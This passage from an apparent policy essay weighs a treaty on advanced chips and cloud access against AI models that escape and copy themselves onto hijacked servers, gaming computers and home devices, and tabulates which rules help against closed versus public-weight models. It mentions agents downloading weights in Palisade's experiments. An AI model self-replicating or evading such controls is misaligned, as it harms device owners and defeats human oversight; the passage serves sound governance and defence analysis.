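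Other governments might refuse to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could succeed without them if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Few companies make these chips or the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. The draft would cut non-members off from AI chips and require approval to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop a project aimed at superintelligence.

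Attacking a country or withholding chips from it would work better against a government with a secret training project than against one that hosts escaped copies through neglect. Few governments would risk a war over some hijacked servers, and copies elsewhere would survive the attack. Withholding chips would do more, since a large model could not spread far in a country with few suitable servers, but it would not remove the television boxes and gaming computers already there.

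The treaty would also give a few governments a great deal of power. Only members could own the restricted chips, and the governing council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The council might be able to switch off other countries' chips remotely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers and suggest narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

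The strength of the case for the treaty depends on whether one expects superintelligence soon. People who do may consider inspections a minor burden. For those worried mainly about self-replicating models of today's ability, the treaty would require a lot of central control and still leave the smallest models running.

### Models whose weights are already public

Weight security and release restrictions come too late for any model that people have already downloaded. A government could order websites to remove the model's weights, which would stop agents from downloading them the way some did in Palisade's experiments, but the copies on private computers would remain. The other rules can still affect a published model, depending on what hardware it needs.

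| Rule | Closed model that has not escaped | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Can prevent the escape | Too late |
| Restriction on open releases | Keeps the developer from publishing it | Too late, but can hold back better versions |
| Declared and inspected chips | Leaves an escaped copy fewer places to run | Same for large models, little effect on small ones |
| Chips with slow links | Hinders training of a successor | Same |
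| Cloud identity checks | Makes renting servers harder | Same |
| Security for home devices | Little effect while the model needs a server | Leaves small models fewer machines to take over |

Rules on chips and cloud accounts could limit the spread of GLM-5.2, because it needs a server to run at a useful speed. But no proposal here would require the owner of a single gaming card to declare it, so the main defences against a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B are security updates, network monitoring and the owner's attention.
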